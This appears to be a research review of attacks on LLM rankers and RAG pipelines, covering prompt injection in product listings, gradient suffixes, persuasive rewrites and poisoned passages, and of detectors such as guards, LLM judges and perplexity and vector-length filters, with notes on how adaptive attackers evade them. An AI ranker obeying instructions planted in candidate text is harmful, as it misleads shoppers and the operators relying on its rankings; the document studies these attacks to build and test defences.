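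## Detecting text written to persuade an LLM ranker

An LLM ranker receives one prompt containing its instructions, the query and the text of every candidate, and outputs a ranking. Nothing in that prompt reliably separates the operator's instructions from text that a seller wrote. A seller can therefore use a document to give the ranker instructions or reasons to prefer one item. Neither requires odd wording, so the text may lack most of the traces that earlier detectors rely on.

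### Instructions, token suffixes and sales copy

Edits aimed at LLM rankers come in roughly three kinds. Prompt injection adds text that tells the ranker what to do, such as list the product first. Optimized token suffixes are strings that a search procedure, usually guided by gradients, adds to the end of the description. Persuasive rewriting argues for the product in ordinary prose.

The kinds can overlap. *GEO-Bench* shows several edits of a listing for a Tefal blender. StealthRank, a gradient method, produced a suffix that starts with "TenderPlease blender also applauded" and ends with an instruction telling the model to promote the blender. In another edit, a language model wrote that the blender's motor "outshines the competition", which most shoppers would take for advertising.

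Plain injection works on most LLM rankers. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a 2025 study of two fixed prompts. One is an instruction to name the attacked passage as the most relevant, and the other redefines what counts as relevant. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two passages, adding either prompt to the end of the losing passage reversed its choice at least 99% of the time. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. Injections succeeded only about 3% of the time against Flan-T5, an older design that processes the whole input with a separate encoder before generating output. However, Flan-T5 couldn't produce valid output when asked to order a whole list.

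Yin and colleagues also re-ranked 100 BM25 results per query with 15 models. The attack lowered average nDCG@10 from 0.658 to 0.295. They put an injection in every irrelevant candidate, which they acknowledge an attacker could rarely do. For 14 of the 15 models, an injection at the end of the passage did more damage than one at the start, so a filter that checks only the opening of a page would miss the more harmful version.

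### What survives retrieval, and what guards catch

In most studies of these attacks, researchers give the edited document directly to the language model. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the document must first compete with others for a place in the model's input. A retriever passes ten Amazon products to an LLM ranker, which passes its top five to a model that recommends three. The attacked product was originally ranked tenth by the LLM ranker, and the attack succeeds if the product is among the three recommended.

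The researchers also tested guards, which are models that companies publish to detect injected instructions or harmful text. The table includes Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, and a version that the researchers fine-tuned on attacks for 104 queries. CORE attacks are long arguments that a language model writes and revises, and TAP searches for a persuasive snippet by querying the target.

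| Attack | Success if retrieval is guaranteed (%) | Success in full pipeline (%) | Prompt Guard, F1 | Fine-tuned guard, F1 | Fine-tuned guard, one attack in ten, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 44 | 15 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| CORE, review | 55 | 47 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CORE, reasoning | 50 | 54 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| TAP | 57 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| StealthRank | 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
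| RAF | 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| STS | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The fixed instruction lost most of its effect because its boilerplate weakened the document's match with the query, and about 40% of the attacked products never reached the top ten. Retrieval helped CORE because its reasoning text repeats the query. The gradient methods (StealthRank, RAF and STS) hardly worked even when retrieval was guaranteed.

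Prompt Guard detected an attack that retrieval had already weakened but missed the three that still worked. Two larger guards, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, were each useful against only one attack.

Fine-tuning fixed this for known attacks, but about 29% of the guard's alarms were false when one document in ten was an attack. Yin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the imbalance between honest and attack documents, which explains most of them. On balanced data, the guard flagged about 2.8% of honest products. With nine honest products for every CORE reasoning attack, that rate would make 20% of the alarms false. The reported figure for this attack is 25%, which implies that the guard flags nearer 3.7% of the honest products that search returns. At that rate, about three in ten lists with no attack in them would still set off an alarm.

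All seven attacks appear in the guard's training data, so its scores don't show how well it would detect a new attack. The classifiers in the Chen benchmark have the same limitation.

### Fifteen methods under one protocol

Because each attack paper uses its own data, prompt and ranker, their results are hard to compare. *GEO-Bench* applies 15 methods to 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products. Every item takes a turn as the target, which gives 729 targets. All methods face the same ranking prompt, and the ranker sees each list in ten random orders. If r is the target's median position and L is the length of the list, then

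gain = (r_before − r_after) / (L − 1)

A product that climbs from eighth to fifth in a list of ten gains 3/9, or 0.33.

The methods differ in access to the main ranker, Llama 3.1 8B:

- **White-box:** STS, RAF and StealthRank use its gradients to build a suffix.
- **Black-box:** Zero-Shot asks a language model once for a persuasive snippet, with no feedback. TAP has a language model propose snippets, tests each on the ranker in two random orders, and expands the best five into three new versions each. It repeats this for up to five levels and needs about 74 ranker calls per target.
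- **No access:** GPT-4o-mini rewrites the description in one of ten fixed styles, such as adding statistics. Content Improvement combines the styles, and LLM Guidance puts a summary for AI readers at the top.

The three detectors are a list of 78 promotional words and phrases, perplexity, and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5 14B. The judge decides whether a description contains content meant to influence an AI ranking system, and its probability of answering "Yes" is the score. Its threshold is set to flag 6% of the original descriptions, the same share as the keyword list. Together, the judge and the keyword list flag 10%.

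In the table, the perplexity ratio is the edited text's perplexity divided by the original's. The last two columns give the gain that remains when the filter replaces each flagged edit with the original text.

| Method | Gain | Perplexity ratio | Judge's AUC | Flagged by judge (%) | Gain left after judge | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.013 | 8.97 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
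| RAF | 0.026 | 1.56 | 0.90 | 55 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 4.32 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| TAP, Llama attacker | 0.179 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 60 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen attacker | 0.177 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 22 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 31 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 76 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
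| Citations | 0.098 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 63 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 74 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 10 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 18 | 0.075 | 0.046 |

STS covers only 30 targets, because its code produced valid suffixes on just one dataset. The four missing styles gained about 0.02 or less.

The attackers with the most access did worst. TAP's gain of 0.179 equals a rise of about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and it moved 24% of its targets to first place. Its lead over Content Improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The order of the methods was similar on three other LLM rankers, although no method gained more than 0.099 on GPT-4o-mini.

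Perplexity is useful only against the gradient suffixes, because every other method in the table made the text more predictable than the original. One of the weak styles, which uses unusual words, raised perplexity by 24% but barely changed the ranking.

The gradient attacks did poorly in a test where the attackers had the ranker's weights but not its ranking prompt, so they optimized each suffix under one prompt and the benchmark tested it under another. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RAF, reports average positions of 3.3 to 4.4 in ten-item lists, where chance would give 5.5. This is a gain of 0.12 to 0.25, whereas *GEO-Bench* found a gain of 0.02 for RAF on the same dataset and ranker. StealthRank's suffixes likewise gained 0.25 under their own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared one.

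An attacker who obtains the deployed prompt might do much better than the results in the table, since the benchmark includes no gradient attack optimized on that prompt. Text produced by gradient attacks is also becoming less conspicuous. In Xing and colleagues' tests on Llama, RAF's edited descriptions had a perplexity of 11 to 16, compared with 50 to 76 for StealthRank's.

### Why a high AUC leaves most of the gain in place

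The judge's AUC for Content Improvement is 0.91, yet 86% of the gain remains after filtering. Part of the reason is that AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a working filter uses only one. Suppose 10% of honest listings are loud advertising, and every edited listing scores above the other 90% but below that 10%. The AUC is then 0.90, but a threshold that flags 6% of honest listings catches no edits, because it lies above every edited listing's score.

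The other part is which edits the judge catches. The gain left after filtering is

R = (1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ · (1 − fᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gain from edit i, and fᵢ is 1 if the filter flags it and 0 if not. If flags had nothing to do with success, flagging 31% of Content Improvement edits would leave 69% of 0.125, or 0.086. The actual figure is 0.108, because most of the flagged edits hadn't promoted their targets anyway. More than 90% of the targets that this style moved to first place got past the judge. Detection rates alone would hide this, so residual gain is the better measure for anyone comparing filters.

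The two versions of TAP gained almost the same amount, but the judge flagged 60% of the edits from the Llama attacker and 22% of those from the Qwen attacker. The Qwen attacker and the judge are the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. The judge may be less likely to flag prose like its own, though the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. A defender should at least test a judge on text from several models.

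The keyword list flags 74% of Content Improvement edits but only 19% of edits that add statistics. With both filters running, no rewriting style keeps a gain above 0.046, while TAP with the Qwen attacker keeps 0.081, nearly half its original gain.

An operator who also runs an ordinary re-ranker might flag items for review when it and the LLM ranker disagree strongly. Added quotations raised products on every LLM ranker but lowered them on a re-ranker that scores each item separately (a gain of −0.103). Nobody seems to have tested this disagreement as a detector, and it would probably miss TAP, which raised products on both kinds of ranker.

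### Thresholds that don't travel between catalogs

*GEO-Bench* set a threshold to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four of its datasets, then applied it to the fifth. Depending on which dataset was left out, the threshold flagged between 0% and 43% of that dataset's honest descriptions.

The 43% is for STSData, the small set of product listings that RAF's tests also use. One of its unedited listings promises "a rich and flavorful cup of coffee". Such copy is promotional even when nobody has tampered with it, which is probably why the judge scores it that way. The keyword list, by contrast, flags none of the STSData originals but 20% of the originals in a mixed set that includes news and debate articles, where words like "first" and "must" are common.

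The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each catalog, but that requires a fair number of trusted listings. STSData has 30, so a 5% threshold there would depend on one or two of them.

### SCI-Defense and its five persuasion devices

*SCI-Defense* replaces the one broad question put to the judge in *GEO-Bench* with separate scores for five devices from research on persuasion and deception. It does this on the theory that text has to give an LLM ranker a reason to put it first. GPT-4o-mini scores each listing from 0 to 1 on each device, using a prompt that gives examples of ordinary and manipulative use.

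| Device | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | One certification, stated plainly | A stack of endorsements from labs and experts |
| Social proof | A normal star rating and review count | "everyone is switching to this" |
| Scarcity and urgency | "ships in 2 days" | A warning that only three are left |
| Comparative claims | A neutral comparison of features | Running down a named competitor |
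| Guided narrative | A description of features | Numbered steps that end in a verdict |

The scores combine as

S = max(Σⱼ wⱼ · sⱼ, b(m))

The weight w is 0.25 for authority, 0.15 for scarcity and 0.20 for each of the others. The largest of the five scores is m, and b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6 · (m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. The detector flags a listing when S reaches 0.55.

One attack in the paper added a long first-person review to a listing for a car hose. The review complained about rival brands by name, and the listing rose from tenth place to first. The judge gave the text 0.9 for guided narrative, 0.8 for comparative claims and 0 for the rest. The weighted sum is only 0.34, but b(0.9) is 0.65, so the detector flags the text.

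In practice, the result depends on the highest-scoring device. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, and the lowest single score that gets a listing flagged is 0.8 (b = 0.59), since 0.7 gives only b = 0.53. A listing that scored 0.5 on all five devices would get S = 0.5 and not be flagged.

Two checks that need less compute handle text that contains no argument. The first measures perplexity over ten-token windows, with a threshold of 20,000. The second compares each candidate with the others for the same query. It looks for unusual density of query terms, numbers and use cases, unusual closeness to the query, and rating claims that contradict the listing's own rating.

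A flagged item goes to the bottom of the ranker's output, and the rest keep their order. The system records which gate flagged the item and, for the judge, all five scores, so a seller can see the reason and appeal. Moving an honest product to tenth place is still a heavy penalty, but the product remains visible, and the error is easier to find than if the product had been deleted. The judge needs one call per candidate. Its prompt includes the names of competing products, so an operator would have to leave those names out to score listings in advance.

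### Strong on product listings, weaker on web pages

The main test uses the CORE attack, in which a language model writes a reasoning text or a set of reviews and revises it until the target ranks first or five rounds have passed. The attacker can query a ranker but knows nothing about the detector. *SCI-Defense* caught 89.6% of reasoning attacks and 96.2% of review attacks, and it flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a product or page into the top three.

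Defences that alter every listing can block nearly as many attacks as the detector. On a smaller set with 105 successful attacks, paraphrasing every listing blocked 98, and cutting every listing to 500 characters blocked 104, the same as the detector. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

These results are strong, but the detector's rubric is not independent of the attack used to test it, even though the detector has no trained parameters. Three of its four designers also worked on CORE, and the judge's example of a high-scoring narrative ("Step 1", "Step 2", "Final Verdict") reads like a CORE reasoning attack. Without the narrative device, recall falls to 59% for reasoning attacks and 40% for reviews.

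Recall depends even more on the kind of page. It was 97.5% and 100% on Amazon products, but 50% and 77% on passages from MS MARCO. An argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch and rarely attacks a rival. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.17 for comparative claims, compared with 0.69 for all attacks. A looser threshold caught just over half of the missed attacks and raised the false-positive rate to 2.5%. The MS MARCO test has only 96 queries, so its figures are rough, but they are the relevant ones for a general search engine.

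Length alone also separates most CORE texts from honest ones. CORE texts have a median of 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest texts, and a rule that flags anything over 3,437 characters caught 87% and 80% of the two attack types at a similar false-positive rate. When the researchers trimmed the attacks to the length of honest texts, the length rule did no better than chance. The persuasion score still ranked most attacks above honest text, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.96, but at its normal threshold the detector flagged only 7% to 18% of them. Trimming also weakened the attacks, which reached the top three in about 18% of cases instead of 51%.

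### What the judge's question leaves out

*SCI-Defense* and *GEO-Bench* tested several of the same kinds of edit. The table shows the percentage that each flagged.

| Edit | GEO-Bench judge | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 76 | 70 |
| Added statistics | 74 | 3 |
| Added citations | 63 | 13 |
| Authoritative tone | 10 | 2 |
| StealthRank suffix | 100 | 22 |

Some of the gap comes from the thresholds, since the first judge flags 6% of honest text and the second detector about 1%. The wording of the judges' prompts probably explains much of the rest. The prompt in *GEO-Bench* covers garbled strings and instructions aimed at the AI. The five persuasion devices include neither, so the *GEO-Bench* judge flagged none of 1,776 StealthRank prompts, and the 22% comes entirely from the perplexity gate. The gate's threshold of 20,000 came from other data. On the StealthRank listings,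 a threshold near 8,800 would have caught more at a 1% false-positive rate.

Text that claims a product suits everyone is the hardest to detect. One attack listed a wide range of users and settings for a product. *SCI-Defense* caught 0.8% of these texts, and they still improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries. Another attack combined mild versions of several persuasive techniques. The detector flagged 26% of those texts but blocked none of the six that reached the top three.

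The rewrites that escaped detection did little harm in these tests. They put a product in the top three for 7% to 9% of queries, compared with 7.1% for the original text. The ranker was GPT-4o-mini, which was also the hardest to manipulate in *GEO-Bench*. Content Improvement gained more than three times as much on Mistral 7B as on GPT-4o-mini, so an operator with a different ranker can't assume that undetected rewrites are harmless.

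A judge's decisions also depend on its exact prompt. When the researchers reworded the prompt, only 72% of 180 texts got the same decision all five times. By contrast, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o changed only 1.1% of decisions on 720 texts. An operator who edits the prompt should set the threshold again.

### Demoting rewritten pages without flagging them

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes GEO Defender for AI search engines that choose five of ten pages and write an answer with citations. GEO Defender never labels a page as manipulated.

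The first stage fine-tunes a small re-ranker. Each training example contains an original page d⁺, a rewritten version dᵃ, and another honest page dᵇ for the same query. Let r(d) be the log of a page's new ranking probability divided by its old one. If training cuts a page's probability from 0.20 to 0.05, r is log 0.25, or −1.39. The main loss is

−log σ(β · [r(d⁺) − r(dᵃ)])

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. It falls as the original gains on the rewrite. A second loss does the same with dᵇ in place of d⁺. A third term, (r(d⁺) − r(dᵇ))², keeps the adjustments to the two honest pages similar, so that their order relative to each other changes little.

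The second stage gives the answering model a library of written rules about which sources to use, keep as a fallback or ignore. A language model drafts the rules by comparing defences that worked with ones that failed, including cases where the defence rejected honest sources. This stage doesn't change the answering model's weights, so it also works with closed models.

Trained with only 36 rewritten pages, GEO Defender cut the share of answers that cited the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2%, averaged over five answering models and seven rewriting methods, four of which were absent from training. Under attack, honest pages received 94.1% as many citations as they did without an attack, compared with 87.8% when the system had no defence.

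Simpler defences did badly. A perplexity filter flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 252 of the 5,544 honest ones (4.5%), so it flagged honest pages at a higher rate. A general warning about manipulated sources lowered GPT-5.5's citations of rewritten pages from 45% to 36% of answers, but its use of honest pages also fell, from 90% to 72% of the normal level. Either stage of GEO Defender alone, the re-ranker or the rules, lowered GPT-5.5's citations of rewritten pages to about 10% of answers. The re-ranker kept 99% of honest citations and the rules kept 78%, so an operator who wants only one stage should choose the re-ranker.

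The 50.3% needs a baseline, though. The undefended re-ranker put the rewritten page in the top five in 345 of 616 cases (56%), and a page picked at random from ten would be there half the time. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models cited the same pages before rewriting. If that figure was anywhere near 50%, then 6.2% means the defence not only cancels an unfair advantage but also pushes a page with the same facts well below where it started.

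The training examples also include no honest pages polished by AI, which GEO-Flag uses as a control. The re-ranker may therefore have learned partly to demote AI-edited prose, which would help it against new rewriting methods but hurt publishers who use AI to fix grammar.

### Honest sellers also persuade

These projects define attacks differently. *GEO-Bench* classifies rewriting a listing to add statistics or quotations as "white-hat", while *SCI-Defense* classifies it as manipulation. Li and colleagues treat similar rewrites as attacks when the purpose is malicious, and write that optimization and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism". If so, a detector that reads only the text can't distinguish optimization from manipulation.

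*SCI-Defense* seems to do little harm to honest sellers who make ordinary edits. It flagged 1.7% of rewrites that only changed the style, for example by making the text more fluent. Of 44 such rewrites that reached the top three, it removed none, while paraphrasing every listing removed 30 and truncation removed 25. But this leniency also lets manipulation through. Of 51 successful rewrites with inflated or invented content, *SCI-Defense* blocked 10, while paraphrasing blocked 35 and truncation blocked 30.

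Those tests leave out honest sellers who make strong claims, the group with the most to lose from a false positive. By design, the judge does not check whether a claim is accurate, so a company with five real certifications could score the same as one that made them up. The honest texts in the tests are existing listings and light rewrites of them, so the 1.2% false-positive rate is weak evidence of how often sellers who make strong but true claims would be wrongly flagged.

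The objection is weakest for instructions to the ranker. Shoppers learn nothing from them, so an operator can block them without asking about intent. The objection is also fairly weak for empty boasts. A ranking is supposed to reflect the product, and "the ultimate choice" adds no information about the product even if the seller believes it. A mild demotion for such boasts, with a stated reason and a way to appeal, seems defensible.

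The objection is strongest for factual claims, since an accurate statistic and an invented one can look identical. *SCI-Defense* proposes a second check, not yet built, that compares claims with the query and the product catalog.

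## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attackers who did not take the detector into account. These rates are upper bounds on the detection rate against an attacker who knows the detector, because that attacker can still use the original attack if no other attack evades detection better.

An adaptive attacker, who optimizes against the detector as well as the ranker, faces a constrained optimization:

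maximize s(q, d′) subject to D(d′) < τ

Here s is the ranker's score for the edited document d′ on query q, D is the detector's suspicion score, and τ is its threshold. An attacker who ignores the detector solves the same problem without the constraint.

Suppose an attacker has four drafts of a page that would rank 1st, 3rd, 6th and 40th. The detector gives them suspicion scores of 0.98, 0.71, 0.44 and 0.10, and flags anything at or above 0.50. An attacker who ignores the detector publishes the top-ranking draft, and the detector flags it. An adaptive attacker publishes the highest-ranking draft that passes, which ranks 6th. The detection rate falls from 100% to zero, and the attacker loses only five places. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would leave the attacker with the draft in 40th place, but the detector would also flag more legitimate pages.

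### Thirteen defences that passed their own tests

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) offers the clearest lesson about adaptive testing, although it comes from outside search. The paper re-examined thirteen published defences, most of them for image classifiers. Almost no defence papers had tried adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Better-designed attacks still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences to well below the published figures.

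One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that accepted an image only if the image kept its label under random noise and a short attack could change that label. The designers assumed that no manipulated image could meet both conditions. Their own adaptive attack pursued four goals at once and made little progress. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched between the original image and a strongly manipulated one for an image that met both conditions. On one standard image collection, this cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% without setting off the detector.

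Another defence's designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool many detectors when only one mattered. Correcting the attack reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defence to hold because it looked so well tested.

An adaptive attack has to target the weakest part of a particular defence, so nobody can automate it or copy it from an earlier paper. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A defence that survives an earlier adaptive attack may therefore still be weak. This probably applies even more to text. An attacker there has to swap whole words and can't make the tiny adjustments possible in an image, which makes optimization harder, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that no successful one exists.

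### Fluency and vector-length tests under attack

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) reports the earliest measurements for ranking. A semantic collision is a text that a model scores as similar in meaning to a query even though the two are unrelated. With access to the re-ranker's weights, the researchers inserted collisions into news articles ranked between 900th and 1,000th for 50 topics. They excluded the query's own words from the collisions, so the articles couldn't rise through keyword matching.

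They compared unconstrained text with two kinds written to have low perplexity. One was reasonably fluent. The other mixed odd words with runs of common ones, such as "of of of", which a language model predicts easily. The last column shows how much real text a GPT-2 perplexity filter would discard at a threshold that catches 90% of the insertions.

| Inserted text | Reached top ten (%) | Reached top 100 (%) | Real text discarded (%) |
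|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 49.9 | 86.7 | 0.8 |
| Low perplexity, repetitive | 20.6 | 69.7 | 29.3 |
| Low perplexity, fluent | 12.3 | 60.6 | 13.7 |

Against either adaptive version, the filter would discard between one in seven and nearly one in three honest texts. It would look excellent if tested only on unconstrained text. The repetitive text did better than the fluent text in every column, although no reader would accept it. An attacker only has to satisfy the detector's measurement, which may be easier than producing the quality it is meant to measure. Counting repeated words would probably catch the repetitive text, at least until an attacker adapted to that too.

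*GASLITEing the Retrieval* tests two detectors on dense retrievers. The attacker plants ten passages to reach people searching for a topic, but knows only a sample of their queries. One detector flags passages with unusually high perplexity, and the other flags passages with unusually long vectors. Each detector's threshold allows no false positives, so it catches a planted passage only if that passage scores higher than every genuine one.

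Both detectors worked well against the ordinary attack. The researchers then tried three ways around the perplexity filter on the retriever E5: penalizing perplexity during optimization, limiting word choices to words to which GPT-2 assigns high probability, and shortening the optimized text to ten tokens. With each method, the attack kept most of its success after filtering. The third relies on ordinary text to offset the short trigger's effect on average perplexity, so measuring perplexity in windows might have caught it. A stricter threshold might not have helped much against the perplexity penalty, because the researchers targeted the average perplexity of unmanipulated passages.

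The length test was much harder to evade. Against a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, the ordinary attack put a planted passage in the top ten for 99.9% of the topic's queries without a filter. The attack modified to keep its vectors short reached 9.6% after filtering. Earlier attacks reached about 0%, and the researchers expect better tuning to raise the modified attack's rate.

### Four detectors and a layered defence

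*SilentRetrieval* describes an attack that plants one document per question to make a RAG system give a chosen wrong answer. The attack optimizes an existing passage for the retriever under a perplexity limit of 50, then has a language model add a sentence stating the false claim. About 95% of unmanipulated passages have a perplexity below 48.6, so the limit keeps the planted document's perplexity within the normal range.

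The table shows the percentage of documents that each detector flagged for this attack and three others. Mahalanobis scoring measures how unusual a document's vector is, given how the vectors of unmanipulated documents vary.

| Detector | Zhong et al. | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 12.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 89.3 | 71.4 | 24.6 | 14.2 |
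| Simplified RAGuard-style classifier | 67.8 | 52.3 | 41.7 | 34.2 |
| Mahalanobis scoring | 72.4 | 58.9 | 38.4 | 31.6 |

SilentRetrieval adapts only to perplexity, so the detection rates in the other three rows are still upper bounds. An attacker who optimized against the classifier might well lower its 34.2% detection rate too. The classifier and Mahalanobis scoring are also hard to judge without false-positive rates. Slightly under 5% of honest passages have a perplexity above 50, so the perplexity filter flags the attack's documents only about twice as often as honest ones.

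Ten human annotators had a similar problem. They flagged 22 of 150 SilentRetrieval documents and 11 of 150 unmanipulated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, they flagged 125 of the 150 documents made with Zhong and colleagues' attack, which has no fluency constraint.

The paper also tests a layered defence that combines BM25 with the dense retriever, re-ranks the results, has the language model answer from each passage separately, and takes a majority vote. These layers don't flag documents, so the table gives the share of questions for which the attack succeeded. The adaptive attacker optimizes against the re-ranker and, in the third row, also adds words that raise the document's BM25 score.

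| Defence | Planted document in top ten (%) | Wrong answer (%) | Wrong answer, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 57.5 | – |
| Re-ranker | 73.2 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| BM25 and re-ranker | 67.3 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| BM25, re-ranker and vote over five passages | 67.3 | 25.6 | Not tested |
| BM25, re-ranker and vote over ten passages | 67.3 | 21.3 | Not tested |

When the attacker adapted to the re-ranker, the share of planted documents in the top ten rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, recovering more than half of what the attack had lost. With BM25 added, adaptation recovered only about a quarter of the loss. This suggests that layers help most when they score text on different criteria, since one text then has to do well on all of them.

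The lowest success rates are the least certain because nobody tested an attack designed to defeat the vote. One planted document can't easily outvote four genuine ones, but an attacker can plant more. Without a defence, planting three documents per question raised the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 69.2%, and three documents would also hold a majority of five votes. The vote also slows the system. The full defence takes 6 times as long as an undefended system with five passages and 11 times as long with ten.

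### Which detectors have faced an adaptive attacker

| Detector | Adaptive test so far |
|---|---|
| Spamicity and grammar tests | None known; some attacks avoid keywords or errors in general |
| Perplexity | Several, and attackers usually get past it |
| Windowed perplexity | None known for fluent ranking attacks |
| Trained text classifiers | None known for ranking attacks |
| Vector length | One, in which most of the attack's success disappeared |
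| Hub scanning | Partial: hubs built for a single topic |
| GMTP | A fluency-constrained attack that doesn't target GMTP's own score |
| ProGRank | One, by its designers |
| TRACE | None known; tested only on PoisonedRAG |
| LLM judges | None that optimizes against the judge |

The attackers in the Chen benchmark knew nothing about the classifiers, so the 99.4% accuracy on known attacks is also an upper bound. Song and colleagues warned in 2020 that a trained filter might catch their collisions only if the attacker was unaware of it. A stronger attacker could use the filter to guide the writing.

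GMTP withstood the fluent attack in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, but that attack aimed for natural-sounding text in general. An adaptive attacker would instead try to keep the probabilities high for the few words that GMTP checks. This may work, since GMTP did poorly against passages with only one optimized token.

Yin and colleagues, who designed ProGRank, tested it against attacks built to evade it. These attacks produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 1.6% of questions on HotpotQA, 3.4% on Natural Questions and 1.9% on MS MARCO, compared with 0.0% for ordinary attacks.

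These low rates are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how the evasive attacks work or report how often they succeed without ProGRank. Evading ProGRank may have made the passages too weak to rank well, which would show that the defence works, or the attack may have been poor, in which case a better one might succeed. ProGRank's random changes also make the results harder to interpret, since a passage that passes on one run may fail on the next. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack's failure is informative only if the attack accounts for all of the defence's randomness.

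TRACE looks for several passages that support the same answer, so an attacker who knew this could try to evade it by planting fewer. TRACE's weak results with a single poisoned passage suggest that this would work.

*GEO-Bench* states that no attacker optimized against its LLM judge and that its detection rates "may be optimistic". *SCI-Defense* assumes an attacker who can query a ranker but doesn't know the defence, and leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work. Its LLM judge would be a fairly easy target because the paper includes the prompt, anyone can use the commercial model it runs on, and a listing usually passes if none of its five persuasion scores reaches 0.8. An attacker could score many drafts and publish the most persuasive one whose scores all stay below 0.8.

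### A test procedure

The weaknesses in these studies suggest a four-step test, which a defender should run on a private copy of the search system.

1. Fix the false-positive rate on separate data. The honest pages should come from the collection that the detector will protect, and a second sample should confirm the rate. The samples have to be large. Three false alarms among 300 pages give a measured rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. With 30 among 3,000, the range is 0.7% to 1.4%. The designers should also make their choices before they look at the test results. *SCI-Defense* discloses that its designers dropped one component after running an earlier version on the test set, although they based the decision on validation data.

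2. Hold out whole families of attack. A family is a kind of edit, such as synonym swaps, triggers, inserted sentences or full rewrites. Training on EMPRA and testing on CRAFT would not be enough, because both insert fluent sentences. The tester should leave out one family at a time, including when setting the threshold, and report the worst result alongside the average.

3. Optimize against the detector. The attacker in the test should have the detector's code, scores and threshold. The attack should be as simple as possible, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. A second test can limit the attacker to what an outsider would realistically see. If the detector has several parts, the attack has to face all of them together.

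4. Count only attacks that changed the ranking. This rule, which *SCI-Defense* follows, made a large difference for web pages, where 63.5% of targets were in the top three before any attack. Only 30 of the 192 attacks on web pages moved a target into the top three from outside it.

If the adaptive attack fails in step 3, two checks can show whether it was too weak. The attack should be able to evade the detector almost every time when it doesn't also have to raise the document's rank, and it should raise the rank about as well as the ordinary attack when there is no detector to evade. If it fails either check, its failure in step 3 is little evidence that the detector works. The tester should also give the attack more time and more random starting points. When Tramèr and colleagues did this for the defence they had expected to hold, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, so they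 were fairly confident that they had found most of the defence's weakness.

### Does evasion cost the attacker too much?

Defenders can argue that even a detector that misses adaptive attacks is somewhat useful, because a document altered to evade it ranks lower than it otherwise would. The measurements support this, but the size of the drop varies enormously.

| Test evaded | Measure of success | Before (%) | After (%) | Source |
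|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, news articles | Top ten | 49.9 | 12.3 to 20.6 | Song and colleagues |
| Perplexity, chat replies | First place | 99.8 | 86.0 to 92.9 | Song and colleagues |
| Perplexity, limit cut from 80 to 30 | Top ten | 87.9 | 76.3 | *SilentRetrieval* |
| Vector length | Top ten | 99.9 | 9.6 | *GASLITEing the Retrieval* |
| Text length | Top three | 51 | 17.5 to 19 | *SCI-Defense* |

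The experiments use different systems, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, evading perplexity detection seems to reduce an attack's success less than it used to. In 2020, an attacker who evaded it lost more than half of the top-ten placements for news articles. SilentRetrieval lost 3.3 percentage points when the perplexity limit fell from 80 to 50, and another 8.3 when it fell to 30. A defender couldn't lower the limit much further, because unmanipulated passages average 28.4 and a limit of 30 would already flag a large share of them.

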